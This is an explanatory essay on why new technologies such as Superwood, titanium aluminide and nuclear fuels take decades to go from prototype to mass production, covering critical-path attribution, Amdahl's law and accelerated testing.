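# Physics, learning and institutions as causes of commercialization delay

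## What the delay between prototype and mass production consists of

Commercialization delay is the time from a first working prototype to sustained production at a price mass-market buyers will pay. It often lasts decades. In *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, dates the first prototypes of today's lithium-ion batteries to the 1980s and their arrival in the mass market to about 2010.

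Engineers, economists and historians explain the delay between prototype and mass production differently. Some point to chemical reactions, fatigue tests and clinical trials that nobody can hurry. Others point to the time manufacturers need to learn to make a product well in large numbers. Still others point to lenders, regulators, customers and missing infrastructure. Most technologies face all of these obstacles, so the disagreement is mainly about how much each one contributes.

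### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A product normally passes through five stages. A working prototype is an object or small batch of material that does what its inventors intended, and they usually make it with laboratory equipment. A pilot line is a small production line where a company tests its manufacturing method on industrial machines. A first-of-a-kind plant is the first full-size commercial plant to use a new process or design. During the production ramp, the company raises output towards the plant's capacity, scraps a smaller share of its parts and learns what each unit actually costs. Wide adoption comes when buyers beyond the first few choose the product for ordinary purposes. Engineers call the steps from laboratory to industrial quantities scale-up, which includes the pilot line, the first plant and much of the ramp.

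A US National Research Council committee studied new materials in the late 1990s for the National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process* and concluded that development rarely runs in a straight line. Some steps overlap, others drop out, and production problems send researchers back to the laboratory. William Coolidge of General Electric (GE) learned to draw tungsten into ductile wire for light bulbs in 1909. Other researchers worked out at least half a century later that potassium from his clay crucibles had made the wire last.

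Superwood, a compressed wood that its makers hope to sell in place of steel, has gone through most of the stages recently enough that we can trace them. Liangbing Hu's group at the University of Maryland began the laboratory work in 2013, according to Dezeen's *Superwood is a chemically modified wood that is stronger than steel*, and published the method in 2018. *Superwood* (Peplow, 2026) describes how the researchers boiled wood in sodium hydroxide and sodium sulphite to remove some of the lignin, the natural glue between the fibres, and some of the hemicellulose around them. They then pressed the wood at 100 °C to about a fifth of its thickness, which brought the cellulose fibres close enough to bond. The delay up to this point was the time it took to find a process that worked at all.

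Next they needed a process that suited a factory. TechSpot reported that Hu cut the production time from more than a week to a few hours. InventWood, the company that licensed the technique, won a $20 million grant from the US Department of Energy in 2022. It also changed the chemistry so that the treatment alters the lignin instead of removing it, which leaves less waste. This was pilot-stage work. The wood was already strong in 2018, but it was still unclear whether machines could make it quickly, cheaply and consistently.

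InventWood then had to build a factory. In October 2024 it announced a "pilot production facility" that would start commercial production in early 2025 (InventWood, 2024). The first commercial batches left the factory, in Frederick, Maryland, in October 2025. Mtech, the University of Maryland's enterprise institute, gives the factory's planned output as one million square feet a year and the company's funding as $50 million, more than $30 million of it in public grants. According to Green Building Advisor, InventWood has talked of plants that would each make 50 to 100 million square feet a year, with a target date some time in 2026. The Frederick factory's planned output is 1 to 2 percent of that, which puts it somewhere between a pilot line and a first-of-a-kind plant. Demand did not hold it back at this scale, since BD+C's *Wood, reinvented, has steel in its competitive crosshairs* reported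 that buyers had already reserved all of the 2025 output.

The production ramp and wide adoption are still to come. InventWood sells cladding and decking at about the luxury price of tropical hardwood, so by the definition above the delay has lasted eight years and continues. Beams would be a more important use. According to Mtech's profile, they would follow "soon after" the 2025 cladding, but Hu described them to Peplow as a long-term hope. Because a failed beam can bring down a building, outside laboratories must test the material and building-code authorities must approve it before it can be used structurally. Timber supply may also limit adoption. The Energy Transitions Commission, a think tank that Peplow cites, estimates that foresters harvest only 11 percent of timber sustainably today, and that wood and other substitutes could cut demand for concrete and steel by less than 10 percent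 in the coming decades.

Plant builders distinguish a first-of-a-kind plant from the later copies, which they call nth-of-a-kind. Cost estimates for an nth-of-a-kind plant assume that somebody has already paid for the earlier ones. Engineers on the first plant design equipment from scratch, correct mistakes on site and train a workforce that has never seen the process. Users, regulators and financiers must also gain confidence in a product that often costs far more than its rivals at first, as Leonardo Paoli and two co-authors argue in the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Participants in the IEA's *Energy Innovation Forum 2026* (2026) called large first plants "marathons" and asked governments to co-operate on insurance and permits, so that the whole negotiation would not have to be repeated for the second and third plants. Such projects can stall. In October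 2025 the Swedish company Stegra, which is building a plant to make steel with hydrogen instead of fossil fuel, said that it needed more than $1 billion in extra funding, and the plant was already late.

### Three families of cause

The causes of delay are of three kinds. *Physical and testing time* is how long a process or test must run before it yields a product or result. *Production know-how* is the skill, machine settings and tooling that people acquire largely by trying to make the product in quantity. *Institutions and markets* covers everything that depends on outsiders' decisions, such as finance, orders, permits, standards and infrastructure.

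All of these causes delayed titanium aluminide, an alloy for jet engines. It weighs about half as much as the nickel alloys it competes with and withstands nearly the same heat. GE began funding research on it in 1956, then withdrew the money, and the work stopped. That was a market cause, and funding remained difficult for decades. According to the history of the alloy in the National Academies' *Materials Needs and R&D Strategy for Future Military Aerospace Propulsion Systems* (2011), no single company could have sustained the work, and joint programmes of industry and government kept it going.

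Missing know-how delayed the alloy at least as long. When a group at the research organisation Battelle tried to forge it with ordinary hammers in the 1960s, it shattered, and engine designers dismissed it as hopelessly brittle. US Air Force researchers took it up again in 1972 and had a more workable version within two years, but they planned to shape parts from powder. In 1975 an executive of a titanium company told them that the industry was not set up for powder and that they should cast the metal. Switching to casting saved them from a dead end but set them back years, and they did not make usable engine parts until the late 1980s. Bob Schafrik, who ran materials engineering at GE Aviation, told the aviation news service AIN (2010) that the alloy took so long to develop because it was hard to process.

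Testing added to the delay. In the 1990s GE ran parts through 1,500 cycles of heating, running and cooling without trouble, yet designers still preferred metals with a long service record, which takes years of flying to build. GE's GEnx eventually became the first commercial aircraft engine with titanium aluminide blades (Bewlay, Nag and colleagues, *TiAl alloys in commercial aircraft engines*). The German engine maker MTU later took its own version to production in seven years, compared with the usual 20 or so for a new material, its chief operating officer told AviTrader (2015). That figure comes from a company promoting its own work, and MTU started with decades of other people's research. If it is roughly right, it suggests that much of the earlier delay went into finding out things that a later developer could look up.

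The families overlap most in certification, the process by which an authority accepts a product as safe. The months a sample spends in the test rig count as physical and testing time, while the rule requiring the test and the wait for an official to review the result count as institutional. The distinction matters because certification can take nearly as long as a patent lasts. The National Academies committee found that companies in aerospace and similar industries therefore favour small improvements to familiar materials, which they can sell while the patent still protects them. In semiconductors, where a faulty part rarely causes deaths, a promising material can reach products within months.

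Each family of causes affects some stages more than others. Physical and testing time matters most while researchers are proving the prototype, and again before adoption in uses where failure is dangerous. Know-how matters most during the pilot line, the first plant and the ramp. Pratt & Whitney had single-crystal metal turbine blades, which resist heat better than ordinary cast blades, by the end of the 1960s, but none reached the commercial market until 1982. Early blades of a related type had failed a military test, and the company spent five years on the remaining metallurgical problems. Even then, too many castings were unusable, and wide use had to wait for better furnaces and process control. Institutions and markets have the most effect on the first full-size plant, which somebody must finance before the product is proven, and on wide adoption. Steel, cement and chemical producers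 reinvest in their plants about every 25 years, according to the IEA (2020), so a new process that misses one round may wait a long time for the next.

### How long the whole delay lasts

Researchers have measured the total delay more often than its parts. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) traces 13 successful products, from cars and cash cards to nuclear power. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) studies the "formative phase" of energy technologies, the early period in which firms try out designs, settle on standards and prepare for large-scale sale. The National Academies committee gave a range of years for each phase in the life of a new material. The last row of the table adds up its ranges for scale-up, transition to production and integration into a product. These sources use different start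 and end points.

| Work | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory test of a prototype | Use reaches 20% of its peak | Median 32 years; range 20 (LCD television) to 69 (car) |
| Bento and colleagues | First regular commercial sales | 2.5% of potential adopters have it | Typically 20 to 30 years; range 4 (an oil-refining process) to 85 (stationary steam engine) |
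| National Academies | Laboratory prototype of a material | Production of a finished product containing it | 4 to more than 30 years |

Much of the time falls after the product goes on sale. Gross and colleagues found the same median, 18 years, from invention to market and from market to widespread use. Prices also fall after launch, by an average of 57 percent from their introductory level by the end of the formative phase, according to Bento and colleagues. In the 13 histories, power technologies took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer and other end-use products. Gross and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that power stations last a long time, and owners seldom scrap a working plant to try a new kind.

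The length of the delay depends on which start and end points are chosen, so a single figure means little without them. According to the IEA, the first solar cell dates to the 1880s and solar power reached 1 percent of world electricity in 2015, about 130 years later. Gross and colleagues count 37 years from Bell Laboratories' silicon cell of 1954 to the first commercial supply to a grid. The IEA has also put the time from first prototype to commercialization at about three decades for both solar panels and electric-car batteries, as Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) reported.

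The studies also disagree about whether the delay is shrinking. Newer products in Gross and colleagues' sample mostly spread faster, but Gross and colleagues warn that their measure makes products whose sales have yet to peak look faster than they are. Bento and colleagues, controlling for price, size and type of technology, found no sign that later technologies finished their formative phase sooner. Fitting into an existing system did shorten the phase. Compact fluorescent bulbs fitted existing lamps and wind turbines fed an existing grid, whereas a technology that offers a new service has to wait for the systems around it to develop.

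### Why the causes need separating

The remedy depends on the cause. If a fatigue test is holding up the product, engineers need an accelerated test, which uses harsher conditions to show years of wear in weeks or months; money for a second factory will not shorten the wait. If too many parts come out faulty, the company needs time running the line and people who have run similar lines. If the product lacks buyers, public purchasing, performance-based payments or tax credits, which Paoli and co-authors recommend, may help, but more laboratory work will not. Several causes usually operate at once, and removing one shortens the delay only if it lies on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

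An article in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia suggests that artificial intelligence could dramatically shorten energy timelines through faster discovery and testing, citing as a precedent a 45,000-fold speed-up in determining protein structures. That would help most where discovery or testing causes the delay. Of the 640 energy technologies the IEA tracks, about 115 are commercially available but still undeployed, and almost 80 of those had been available for more than five years. Around half belong to hydrogen, carbon capture and the efficiency and electrification of buildings. Buyers in these fields often gain little from lower emissions, so the share of available but undeployed technologies may well be smaller among ordinary consumer goods. For the technologies on the IEA's list, though, faster research would mainly increase the number awaiting deployment.

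## What it means to blame a share of a delay on one cause

Suppose a product takes nine years to get from prototype to market, and an analyst blames 40 percent of the delay on regulation. The analyst might mean that the company had permit applications open for 40 percent of those years, that the product would have arrived 40 percent sooner without permits, or that regulation deserves 40 percent of the blame when several things ran late together. If every step waits for the one before it, the three percentages are the same. But some steps overlap in most projects, and then the percentages can be far apart.

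### The critical path and the removable share

Engineers use the critical path method to find which steps determine a project's finishing date. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s. Engineers list every activity, estimate how long each will take and note which ones must finish before others can start. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent activities, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. An activity off this path has float, the time it can slip without delaying the finish.

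A simplified example project has three steps. Testing takes six years. Permitting takes five years and runs alongside testing. Construction takes three years and cannot start until both are complete, so the project lasts nine years. Testing and construction form the critical path, and permitting has one year of float.

The removable share of a cause is the part of the delay that would disappear if that cause were removed and everything else stayed the same.

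| What goes away | Project length (years) | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Permitting | 9 | 0 |
| Testing | 8 | 1 |
| Construction | 6 | 3 |
| Testing and permitting | 3 | 6 |

Permitting takes up five of the nine years, or 56 percent, but its removable share is zero. Testing has a removable share of one year, because without it construction would still have to wait for the permits. The two removable shares add up to one year, but removing both causes would save six.

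Removable shares also change when something else in the project changes. If an accelerated test cut testing from six years to one, the project would take eight years, and abolishing permits would then save four. Permits would have been harmless only until the test improved. Something similar happens in large projects. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, studied 77 projects with combined budgets of more than $10 billion. Larger schedules had a smaller fraction of their activities on the critical path, and delays spread through the whole network of activities. A manager who watches only the critical path can therefore miss an activity that is about to join it.

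The shares can also add up to more than 100 percent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that this can happen with the fractions of a disease attributable to different exposures. If some people fall ill only when they meet two exposures together, removing either one prevents those cases, so those cases count in full toward both fractions. Suppose a company developing a product tests four designs one after another, at 18 months each, and only the last one works. Picking the right design at the start would save four and a half of the six years, or 75 percent. Making each test four times as fast would also save 75 percent.

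Construction lawyers have had to deal with overlapping causes because compensation depends on how a delay is attributed. BCLP's *Concurrent delay* describes a dispute in which late steelwork and a late roof held up a building's interior finishes over the same period. Fixing only one of them would not have let the finishes start earlier. A contractor seeking compensation must show that the loss would not have happened "but for" the other side's failure, which is in effect a test of removable share. If two causes are each enough to produce the delay, both fail the test, and the delay seems to have no cause.

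Mastrandrea argues in *Concurrent delay in construction* that English courts should recognise every independent cause that would have been enough to delay completion, and then divide the responsibility. The paper cites a 1970 case in which client and contractor had both helped to cause a 58-week overrun. Lord Justice Salmon wanted a lower court to decide the split, but thought that "opinions may reasonably differ" on it.

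### Averaging over the order of removal

Game theorists have a more systematic way to divide an outcome that several causes produce together. In the nine-year project, removing permitting first saves nothing, and removing testing afterwards saves six years. Removing testing first saves one year, and removing permitting afterwards saves five. Averaged over the two orders, permitting accounts for (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5 years and testing for (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5. Construction accounts for three years in any order, so the three shares now add up to nine.

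This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains of co-operation. With more than two causes, the analyst averages over every possible order. For two parallel steps lasting *a* and *b* years, where *a* is longer, the shorter step accounts for *b*/2 years of the delay and the longer one for *a* − *b*/2. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method to economists because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up exactly, the order in which the causes are listed doesn't change them, a cause that never affects the outcome gets no share, and scaling the outcome scales every share by the same factor.

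These conditions suit people who have to divide a cost. Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa (2024), in *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects*, designed their version for joint projects in which several parties must share the cost of finishing late. The average is less useful for someone deciding what to reform, because no single reform in the example saves 2.5 years. Abolishing permits saves nothing while testing still takes six years, and saves five years once testing is gone. If a minister expected both to be abolished eventually and thought either equally likely to go first, the expected saving from abolishing permits would be 2.5 years. A minister who knows the order should use the saving for that order, and one planning both reforms should compare their joint cost with the joint saving of six years.

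The average also depends on choices the analyst makes before calculating it, such as how to count the causes. Suppose permitting consists of an environmental permit and a safety permit, which take five years each and run at the same time. Treated as separate causes, they get 1.7 years each, or 3.3 together, and testing drops to 2.7. Permitting then replaces testing as the largest cause, although no date in the project has changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found the same weakness in machine learning, where adding an exact copy of one variable changes the shares of the others even if the model's predictions stay the same. An extension of the method that Audoly and colleagues describe treats a group of causes as one unit, which would bring permitting back to 2.5 years, but the analyst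 still has to decide which causes belong in a group.

The shares also depend on the baseline. Removing a cause entirely is often unrealistic, because a sensible permit review takes some time. If the fastest acceptable review takes two years and the fastest acceptable test takes four, the two reforms together save two years, with 0.5 years attributed to permitting and 1.5 to testing. The range of durations expected beforehand matters too. In one example from Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, two parallel activities each take seven units of time and make a project one unit late. Both had an expected length of five units, but one could have taken anything from zero to ten and the other only from two to eight. The more predictable activity gets 68 percent of the blame.

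In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) objected to such shares when causes interact. When two bricklayers work on the same wall, counting each one's bricks is a fair measure of what each contributed. When one worker only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick cannot show who contributed more. Lewontin also warned against using a share to predict what an intervention will do. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait within a population, a simple change of environment may still alter the trait completely.

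When steps follow one another, an analyst can add up the years each one takes. When steps overlap, or repeat because an earlier one failed, the delay is hard to divide among them. A statement such as "without permits, and with testing as it is today, the project would finish in nine years" is then more informative than any percentage.

### The ceiling on speeding up one part

Even when steps do follow one another, speeding up one of them has a limited effect on the total time. Amdahl (1967) used this argument against the idea that connecting many processors would make computers much faster. About 40 percent of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought engineers might halve this portion but were unlikely to cut it to a third, so the housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the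 sequential speed.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the argument is now known as Amdahl's law and has a simple formula. If a fraction *f* of a serial delay becomes *k* times shorter, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

The denominator is the new length as a fraction of the old one. It is the sum of the untouched part, 1 − *f*, and the shortened part, *f*/*k*. The speed-up never exceeds 1 / (1 − *f*), however large *k* becomes.

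If a new tool makes six years of work in a ten-year delay ten times faster, then *f* = 0.6 and *k* = 10. The six years shrink to 0.6, the project takes 4.6 years, and the speed-up is about 2.2. If the tool did that work instantly, four years would remain and the speed-up would be 2.5. Doubling the tool's speed, to *k* = 20, cuts the total only to 4.3 years, while extending the tool to two more years of the work at the original tenfold speed cuts it to 2.8. Beyond a certain point, widening the range of work a tool can do saves more time than making the tool faster.

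The formula assumes that steps happen one after another. In the nine-year project, testing takes up two thirds of the critical path, so with *f* = 0.67 and *k* = 10, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.5. But the permits, which run in parallel with testing, would still take five years and construction three, so the project would finish in eight years, a speed-up of 1.125. When steps run in parallel, the formula gives only an upper limit.

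*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). AI agents take the place of Amdahl's processors, and the sequential remainder is the part of a task that is new enough to need human thought. Adding agents does not shorten that part. The simulations show what follows from the model and were not meant to prove it, so the size of that part in real work is still an open question.

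That remainder varies between fields. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects mathematics and other formal subjects to speed up more at first, because software such as the proof checker Lean can verify results automatically, while checking results takes longer in other sciences. AI may also remove some of these obstacles, for example by matching patients to clinical trials. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimates that AI agents can shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about ten weeks (reported in Axios, *AI brings savings to clinical trials*, 2026). That would save about 3 percent of the time in a six-year programme.

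### Finishing more projects and finishing one sooner

Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish per year. A company that runs ten nine-year projects at once instead of one has ten times the throughput, but its latency is still nine years, so customers wait just as long for the first product. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes the same point about AI agents, citing the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl. With more agents, people can take on more routine work in the same time, even if no single difficult task finishes sooner.

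Higher throughput shortens a programme that consists of repeated attempts. The company with four candidate designs could run all four 18-month tests at once and find the working design in 18 months instead of six years. But it would need four sets of test equipment and would have to know all four designs in advance. If the engineers get the idea for the second design from the failure of the first, they cannot run the tests together.

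### What "irreducible" can mean

A step may take as long as it does because of physics, the method in use, or the standard of proof that somebody demands. Only a limit set by physics would stay the same under better methods and different rules, but people sometimes call a waiting time irreducible just because nobody has shortened it yet. The first Superwood treatment took a week or more, but that was a limit of the method, since Hu later cut the time to a few hours.

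Biology sets firmer limits. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, points out that human bodies need time to metabolise a drug and develop side effects. If a side effect appears only after two years of treatment, no one can observe it in a patient who has taken the drug for one year. But regulators decide how many years of observation to require before approval, and that depends on how much risk of late side effects they will accept.

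Osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle, shows how the standard of proof can set the length of a test. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people in a late-stage trial and follow them for three to five years, because even patients at high risk seldom break a bone. At the same yearly fracture rate, 10,000 people followed for four years would have about as many fractures as 20,000 followed for two. Part of the delay therefore comes from the choice of trial size, although a larger trial takes longer to recruit and the drug needs some time to strengthen bone.

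Companies could finish trials years sooner if regulators accepted a surrogate endpoint, a measurable marker that predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density for osteoporosis. According to Teslo, researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density formally accepted, and the obstacles were scattered trial data, weak funding and an opaque approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. The stricter standard still has a purpose, because a drug could make bones denser without making them much harder to break, and a regulator who relied on density might approve a drug that does not help.

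### Evidence that can separate the causes

Nobody can run the same product launch twice, once with permits and once without. Researchers have to look for situations that come close.

In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control change one cause while leaving others roughly alone. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that used this approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted short-term surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, which the study attributed to shorter trials that left more of the patent's life for sales. It estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent. But blood cancers also differ from solid tumours in their biology, which may attract investors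 too. And the study measured investment, which shows how companies respond to a delay but not what caused it.

Comparing the same kind of project in two countries keeps the physics constant, so any difference in time must come from something else. In Australia, most early drug trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator. American companies usually have to apply to the FDA as well as to an ethics board. Teslo reports that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast, but the figure is based on informal interviews with industry leaders. Even good records would not isolate the effect of the rules, because countries also differ in wages, suppliers and experience. Comparisons of matched nuclear reactors have the same problem.

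Engineering accounts, such as the history of titanium aluminide, reconstruct the order of events and can show which activity was holding up the others. Their writers usually took part in the project and know how it ended, and in a legal dispute they may work for one side. In the Scottish case City Inn v Shepherd Construction, the court criticised reconstructions of the critical path because a small error could invalidate the whole analysis. The findings of Vazquez and colleagues are another reason for caution, since an account that follows only the critical path leaves out delays that built up elsewhere.

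A crash programme, in which a government pays whatever is necessary and guarantees a buyer, removes most of the delay that comes from finance and demand. The remaining delay should be closer to the time that physical processes and the build-up of know-how require. But governments tend to choose projects that already look feasible, so these programmes may finish sooner than a typical technology could. They also change many things at once, as when COVID-19 vaccines received money, overlapping trials and faster reviews together. If a crash programme shortened both testing and permitting in the nine-year project, it could save up to six years, but we could not tell from the finishing date alone how much time either change would have saved without the other.

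## Time that physical processes and tests take

A project with unlimited money and no permits to wait for would still take time, because some processes and tests run at a pace that nobody knows how to change. This time falls into three kinds. Process time is how long a manufacturing step itself takes. Exposure time is how long a sample must spend under heat, load, corrosion or radiation before the damage shows. Sequence time builds up when engineers need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.

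### Process, exposure and sequence time

Process time is usually shorter than the delays caused by learning and institutions. Builders normally judge concrete by its strength after 28 days. A furnace pulls a silicon crystal out of the melt at about a millimetre a minute, so a two-metre ingot takes more than 30 hours. A wafer of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory, although for much of that time it is waiting for a free machine. Process time holds up a new product mainly because each trial has to go through the whole process. A chip design that needs three rounds of corrections goes through the factory four times, which takes about a year.

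Testing how a material holds up under prolonged load or radiation can take decades. Creep is the slow stretching of a material under a steady load, usually at high temperature. *A Bayesian framework for prediction of longterm creep lives* draws on tests of a stainless steel, 316H, in which some samples took more than 200,000 hours (nearly 23 years) to break. Engineers measure radiation damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times that radiation knocks each atom out of place. Some advanced reactor designs need parts that survive 200 dpa, and according to *Ion Beam Method Qualifies Nuclear Reactor Materials 1,000x Faster Than Test Reactors* (2026), reaching that dose in a test reactor could take more than a decade.

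Fatigue, the cracking of a part under repeated loads, depends more on the number of load cycles than on the time they take. Ten million cycles take nearly four months at one per second but less than two and a half days at 50 per second. The faster test can replace the slower one only if nothing else damages the part over time. In salt water, corrosion also attacks the crack, and faster cycling gives it less time to do so.

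Developers have historically needed 20 years or more to qualify a new nuclear fuel. *Accelerated Fuel Qualification*, a conference paper on burst tests of fuel tubes, attributes this to "extensive sequential testing". A single irradiation at normal power can last up to 12 years. Developers spend the rest of the time choosing a material, making samples, examining them after irradiation and starting again with what they learned.

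### How an accelerated test works

Heat speeds up most chemical reactions and most movement of atoms through solids. Engineers can therefore bake a product for weeks to learn how it will age over years. They usually convert one time into the other with a formula named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius:

acceleration factor = exp[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

*E* is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), the energy that atoms need for the damaging reaction to happen. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

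Suppose a manufacturer tests an electronic part at 125 °C (398 K), and customers will use it at 55 °C (328 K). The difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvin, divided by *k*, is about 6.2 per eV. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the exponent is 4.35 and the factor is about 78, so a test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, represents about nine years of use. With 0.5 eV, the factor is only about 22, and the same test represents less than three years.

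| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | 1,000 hours at 125 °C stand for | Test needed to show nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 9 years | 6 weeks |

A single test cannot show which row applies, so engineers find the activation energy *E* by running batches at three or more temperatures and plotting the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/*T*. The slope of the line gives *E*. A manufacturer who assumes 0.7 eV instead may promise customers three times the part's actual life.

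The formula also assumes that the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures. Suppose corrosion, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, destroys the part after 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and a slow-growing crack, at 0.3 eV, would destroy it after 5,000. Every sample fails from corrosion before the crack matters, so the engineers see only corrosion and predict a life of nine years at 55 °C. But cooling to 55 °C slows the crack by a factor of only 6.5, so the crack breaks the part in less than four years of ordinary use.

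Higher temperatures make tests shorter and this mistake more likely. At 150 °C the factor for 0.7 eV rises to about 260, so a test of less than two weeks can represent nine years, but the material may by then be in a condition it would never reach in service. Beausoleil, Patnaik and colleagues (2026), in *FAST Irradiations, Postirradiation Examinations, and Modeling of U-Mo*, found such a change in a uranium-molybdenum alloy, a candidate fuel for small reactors, when they irradiated small pins at a range of temperatures and cut them open. Solid pins swelled little and retained their fission gas up to a threshold between 400 and 450 °C, above which they swelled rapidly. The cooler pins had large connected pores throughout, while the hotter ones had zones with networks of small pores. Extrapolating from tests above the threshold would therefore lead to rejecting a fuel that works well at 350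 °C, while extrapolating upwards from the cooler tests would lead to approving it for temperatures at which it fails. Ring-shaped pins, which partly restrained their own swelling, released very little gas up to 500 °C.

Statistical methods can improve extrapolation when long records exist. Engineers have traditionally predicted creep life with the Larson-Miller method, which combines temperature and time into a single number so that a short, hot test can replace a long, cooler one. The Bayesian creep framework adds information about the material's structure and predicted the long 316H tests more accurately than Larson-Miller, which researchers could establish only because those tests had begun decades earlier.

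### Accelerating nuclear fuel qualification

Qualifying a nuclear fuel means showing that fuel made to a given specification behaves as assumed in the reactor's safety case, and reliably enough for the plant to run economically. In the United States, the developer submits the evidence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Qualification usually takes 20 years or more. The Accelerated Fuel Qualification Working Group's *Accelerated Fuel Qualification White Paper* (2021) proposed a way to cut this to as few as five. The group's members are reactor and fuel companies and US national laboratories, which stand to gain if regulators accept the method.

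Developers who follow the proposal begin with existing data. They list everything that could make the fuel fail and rank each item by how important it is and how well it is understood. They then run experiments on the behaviour that is important but poorly understood. Meanwhile, modellers build simulations from the underlying physics, such as how fast gas atoms move through a crystal. The older practice was to fit a curve to measurements from many irradiated fuel rods, which is unreliable outside the conditions in which those rods operated.

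The group expects to save most of the time in the next stage. Experimenters run separate-effects tests, each isolating one behaviour, while modellers compare the results with their predictions and suggest what to measure next. Under the older approach, much of this work happened in sequence. Once the model predicts well, the developer uses it to choose the design and operating limits.

The developer runs integral tests only after that, putting a complete piece of fuel and its cladding, a metal or ceramic tube, into a reactor together. The group expects to need fewer of these tests because they now confirm a prediction instead of supplying all the data. It still requires a final demonstration at near full scale in realistic conditions, and it expects the NRC's review to stay much the same.

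Idaho National Laboratory's method, fission accelerated steady-state testing (FAST), shortens irradiation by using thinner fuel rods. The temperature difference between the centre of a rod and its surface depends on the heat produced per metre of rod, not on the rod's thickness. A rod half as thick can therefore produce the same heat per metre and reach the same peak temperature. Because it has a quarter of the volume, each cubic millimetre undergoes fission four times as fast, and the fuel reaches a given burnup (the share of its atoms that have split) in a quarter of the time. By this calculation, a 12-year irradiation takes three years at half the diameter and 16 months at a third. The white paper gives two to three years at half the diameter and one to two years at a third.

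A thin rod isn't a perfect copy of a full-size one. Its temperature gradient is twice as steep because the same drop occurs over half the distance. Neutrons damage the cladding no faster than before, so fuel that has aged 12 years sits inside cladding that has aged three. Fission also leaves gas atoms in the fuel, which need time to escape. A rod that burns four times as fast gives them a quarter of the time, although the faster fission also speeds up their movement. *Behavior of inert fission gas under accelerated irradiation* warns that burnup may no longer be an adequate measure for interpreting such tests and that analysts also need to account for the fission rate. As with the electronic part that has two weaknesses, the test speeds up some changes more than others.

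Oak Ridge National Laboratory's MiniFuel experiments use fuel specimens smaller than four cubic millimetres. *Nuclear fuel irradiation testbed for nuclear security applications* estimates that a fuel for an ordinary power reactor would need over five years of normal irradiation to approach its required burnup, whereas MiniFuel could reveal problems in less than one. But the specimens have no cladding to press against or react with, so MiniFuel suits separate-effects tests.

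### What the method has produced so far

The journal Nuclear Technology published seven papers on the approach in its January 2026 *Special Issue on Accelerated Fuel Qualification* (2026). Most of them develop models or plans. *Multiscale Modeling of the Mechanical Response of Silicon Carbide Composite* (Jacobsen, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) presents four models of a ceramic cladding, from bundles of fibres up to the whole fuel system. The models matched early separate-effects data well, but a single model that predicts performance inside a reactor is still a goal. *Utilization of AI/ML Technologies for Fuel Thermal-Hydraulic Methodology Development in Westinghouse* (Tatli, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning tools, also still under development, that predict, among other things, the heat level at which water stops cooling the fuel properly.

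Choi, Rizk and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Fuel Qualification of Fast Modular Reactor Fuel in a Thermal Reactor*, simulated a FAST-style test for a gas-cooled reactor and found that pellets 45 percent smaller in diameter would reach the target burnup three times as fast at the same temperature, close to the result of the arithmetic above. The irradiations at Idaho had not yet been done. Nelson, Adorno Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Role of Accelerated Burnup Irradiation Testing in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification*, note that specialists have known about accelerated burnup for decades without working out how to use it as evidence for qualification. Their first priority for further research is how the fission rate affects diffusion and the fuel's internal structure. Of the seven papers, only the study of uranium-molybdenum pins rests mainly on newly irradiated fuel.

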